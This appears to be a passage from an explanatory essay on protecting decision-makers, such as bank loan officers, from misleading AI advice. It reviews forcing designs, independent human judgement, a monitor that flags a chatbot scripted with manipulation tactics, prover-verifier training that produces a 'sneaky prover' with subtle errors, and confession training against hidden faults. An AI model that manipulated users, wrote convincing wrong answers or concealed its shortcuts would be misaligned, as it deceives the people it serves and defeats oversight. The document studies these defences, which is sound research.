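With forcing, people corrected 27 percent of the AI's wrong suggestions, up from 8 percent, but people without AI still did much better on those meals. Overall accuracy hardly changed. If a quarter of the suggestions were wrong, the figures imply that success on the other meals fell from roughly 72 to 67 percent, so people caught more wrong suggestions but also followed fewer correct ones.

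Participants rated the forcing designs as more complex than immediate suggestions. When the AI was wrong, people tended to do best with the designs they liked and trusted least, so a bank that chose its software by staff satisfaction might choose the wrong design. A 30-second wait on each of 100 applications would also add 50 minutes to an officer's day, although the officer could spend some of that time reading the files.

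Buçinca and colleagues split participants into two halves by how much they enjoy mental effort. Both halves became better at picking the right ingredient when the AI was wrong, but only the half that enjoys mental effort more improved significantly on the whole task, which included finding the best replacement.

Later evidence is less favourable. *Who Does What?* (2026), a paper on the roles people give language models in decisions, cites work in which forcing increased people's bias towards automated advice. *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which 373 people judged the risk of violence in psychiatric cases, and three forcing designs failed to reduce the bias from AI recommendations.

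Committing to an answer before consulting the AI is also weak protection against someone who wants to mislead. Participants in Danry and colleagues' news experiment and Sabour and colleagues' study all gave their own ratings first, and many still shifted them in the wrong direction.

### Keeping the advice out of sight

Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, propose that a person and the AI judge each case separately, without the person seeing the AI's answer. If they agree, the decision stands, and if they disagree, a second person breaks the tie, also without AI advice. The researchers simulated this procedure by combining judgements that people had already made in ten datasets, on subjects such as skin cancer, deepfakes and rearrest.

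The procedure was about 4.5 percentage points more accurate than giving people the AI's advice. It gained 10.4 points when the AI was right and lost 11.9 when it was wrong. Since the AI was right 77 percent of the time, the gains outweighed the losses. If both effects stayed the same size, the break-even point would come where

p × 10.4 = (1 − p) × 11.9

which gives p = 0.53, so an AI that was right less often than that would make the procedure worse than ordinary advice.

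The losses arise because cases that are hard for the AI are often hard for people too. When the first person disagreed with a wrong AI answer, the tiebreaker rejected the AI's answer only 47 percent of the time. People who received wrong advice that contradicted their own judgement ignored it 80 percent of the time, largely because they seldom changed their minds, whether or not the advice was right. When they disagreed with right advice, they adopted it only 34 percent of the time, whereas tiebreakers sided with the AI in 71 percent of disagreements where it was right.

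This design removes one route to manipulation, since a persuasive explanation has no effect on people who never read it. It does less against a provider that tampers with the recommendation itself. If the first person makes the same mistake as a false recommendation, no one looks at the case again and the recommendation succeeds. Going by the ten datasets, the bank must also pay for a second opinion in 22 to 49 percent of cases.

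### A monitor that watches the assistant

Poonsiriwong and colleagues tested their protection on a chatbot scripted to steer people, using five tactics at set points. 150 people used the chatbot to plan a trip to Paris and research a work presentation. In one tactic, it praised one hotel warmly and gave another a single flat sentence, although the praised hotel cost more and had lower ratings. The other tactics were flattery, claims to human experience, introducing topics the user hadn't raised, and encouraging harmful choices.

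A separate program, built on a different company's model and shown as a cartoon dog, could read the conversation and bark when it detected a tactic. Some participants saw only these warnings. Others also had to write a reply before continuing, and two other groups read about the tactics beforehand instead. Participants with no help followed 71.7 percent of the steered recommendations. Those who saw only the warnings followed 53.7 percent, the only significant improvement. Those who also had to reply followed 63.0 percent, which did not differ significantly from either figure.

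The warnings worked even though 80 percent of participants flagged none of the scripted messages when they could flag any message they thought manipulative. A bank that relied on complaints from its officers would therefore learn little about whether its assistant was steering them.

The compliance figures cover only the steered recommendations, so they do not show how often warnings lead people to reject good ones. The researchers also gave the monitor definitions of the same five tactics they had written into the chatbot. A real provider could use other tactics, or invent a fact about an applicant that looks like ordinary advice. Still, the bank can get the monitor from someone other than the assistant's provider, which is an advantage over disclaimers and two-sided explanations.

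### Training a model against a weaker checker

The remaining methods change the model itself. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, call a solution legible if a reader can check whether it is correct, regardless of how the model arrived at it. They trained models at OpenAI to write legible solutions to grade-school mathematics problems by repeating three steps:

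1. They train a small model, the verifier, to predict whether a written solution is correct.
2. They train a larger model, the prover, to play two roles. As a helpful prover it earns reward for solutions that are correct and convince the verifier. As a sneaky prover it earns reward for solutions that are wrong and convince the verifier.
3. They add the new solutions to the verifier's training data and start again.

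The aim is a pair of models with two properties. Completeness means that the helpful prover is always right and the verifier always accepts its solutions. Soundness means that the verifier rejects every wrong solution that any prover of the same kind could write. Kirchner and colleagues prove that, for provers with unlimited computing power, both properties hold exactly when the game reaches an equilibrium in which the verifier commits to a strategy and the provers respond as well as they can. Real language models do not meet the proof's assumptions, so the researchers look for a prover that is usually right and a verifier that is hard to fool.

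Here the helpful prover gains from being convincing only when it is also correct, whereas in Wen and colleagues' study a convincing wrong answer scored as well as a convincing right one. As training went on, people working under time pressure became better at judging the helpful prover's solutions, although only a small model had done the checking during training. However, a prover trained only to get the right answer solved more problems, though people found its solutions harder to check.

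The method requires training problems with known answers. A bank learns whether the applicants it approves repay their loans, but never whether those it refuses would have. Even a default does not prove that approval was a mistake, since some loans with a 5 percent risk of default will default. Kirchner and colleagues leave it to later work to find a way to train without known answers.

The experiment also produced a model that could mislead people. Over the same training, people became worse at judging the sneaky prover's solutions, which contained increasingly subtle mistakes. A provider could run such a model in either the helpful or the sneaky role, and an officer who had learned to trust clear, orderly solutions would struggle to tell which kind he was reading. The bank might protect him by running its own copy of the verifier, but the researchers tested the verifier only against a limited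 range of attacks.

### Rewarding an honest report

OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 to follow its answer with a confession, a separate report on whether it had complied with its instructions and policies (*Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions*, 2025). A grader scored the report only for honesty, and that score did not affect the reward for the answer.

The separation is meant to stop a penalty from teaching the model to hide its faults, as later happened in the training run that Google analysed in its *Gemini 4 Argon* report. A model that admits a shortcut in a separate report keeps the points the shortcut earned and gets a further reward for honesty. OpenAI found that the model often confessed to faults its answer had concealed, and that training made its confessions modestly more honest.

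The incentive works only if telling the truth is an easier way to earn a high honesty score than deceiving the grader. It could also disappear if developers later used confessions to decide which behaviour to penalise. A confession cannot reveal a mistake the model has not detected, so a doctor could receive a wrong diagnosis along with an honest report that nothing was wrong.

A dishonest provider is a harder case. If a bank's assistant has secret instructions to favour loans that come with insurance, and it follows them, it has complied with its instructions and may have no violation to report. The provider also controls the training and decides whether the officer sees the report. An auditor with access to the assistant could plant such an instruction and count how often the report discloses it.
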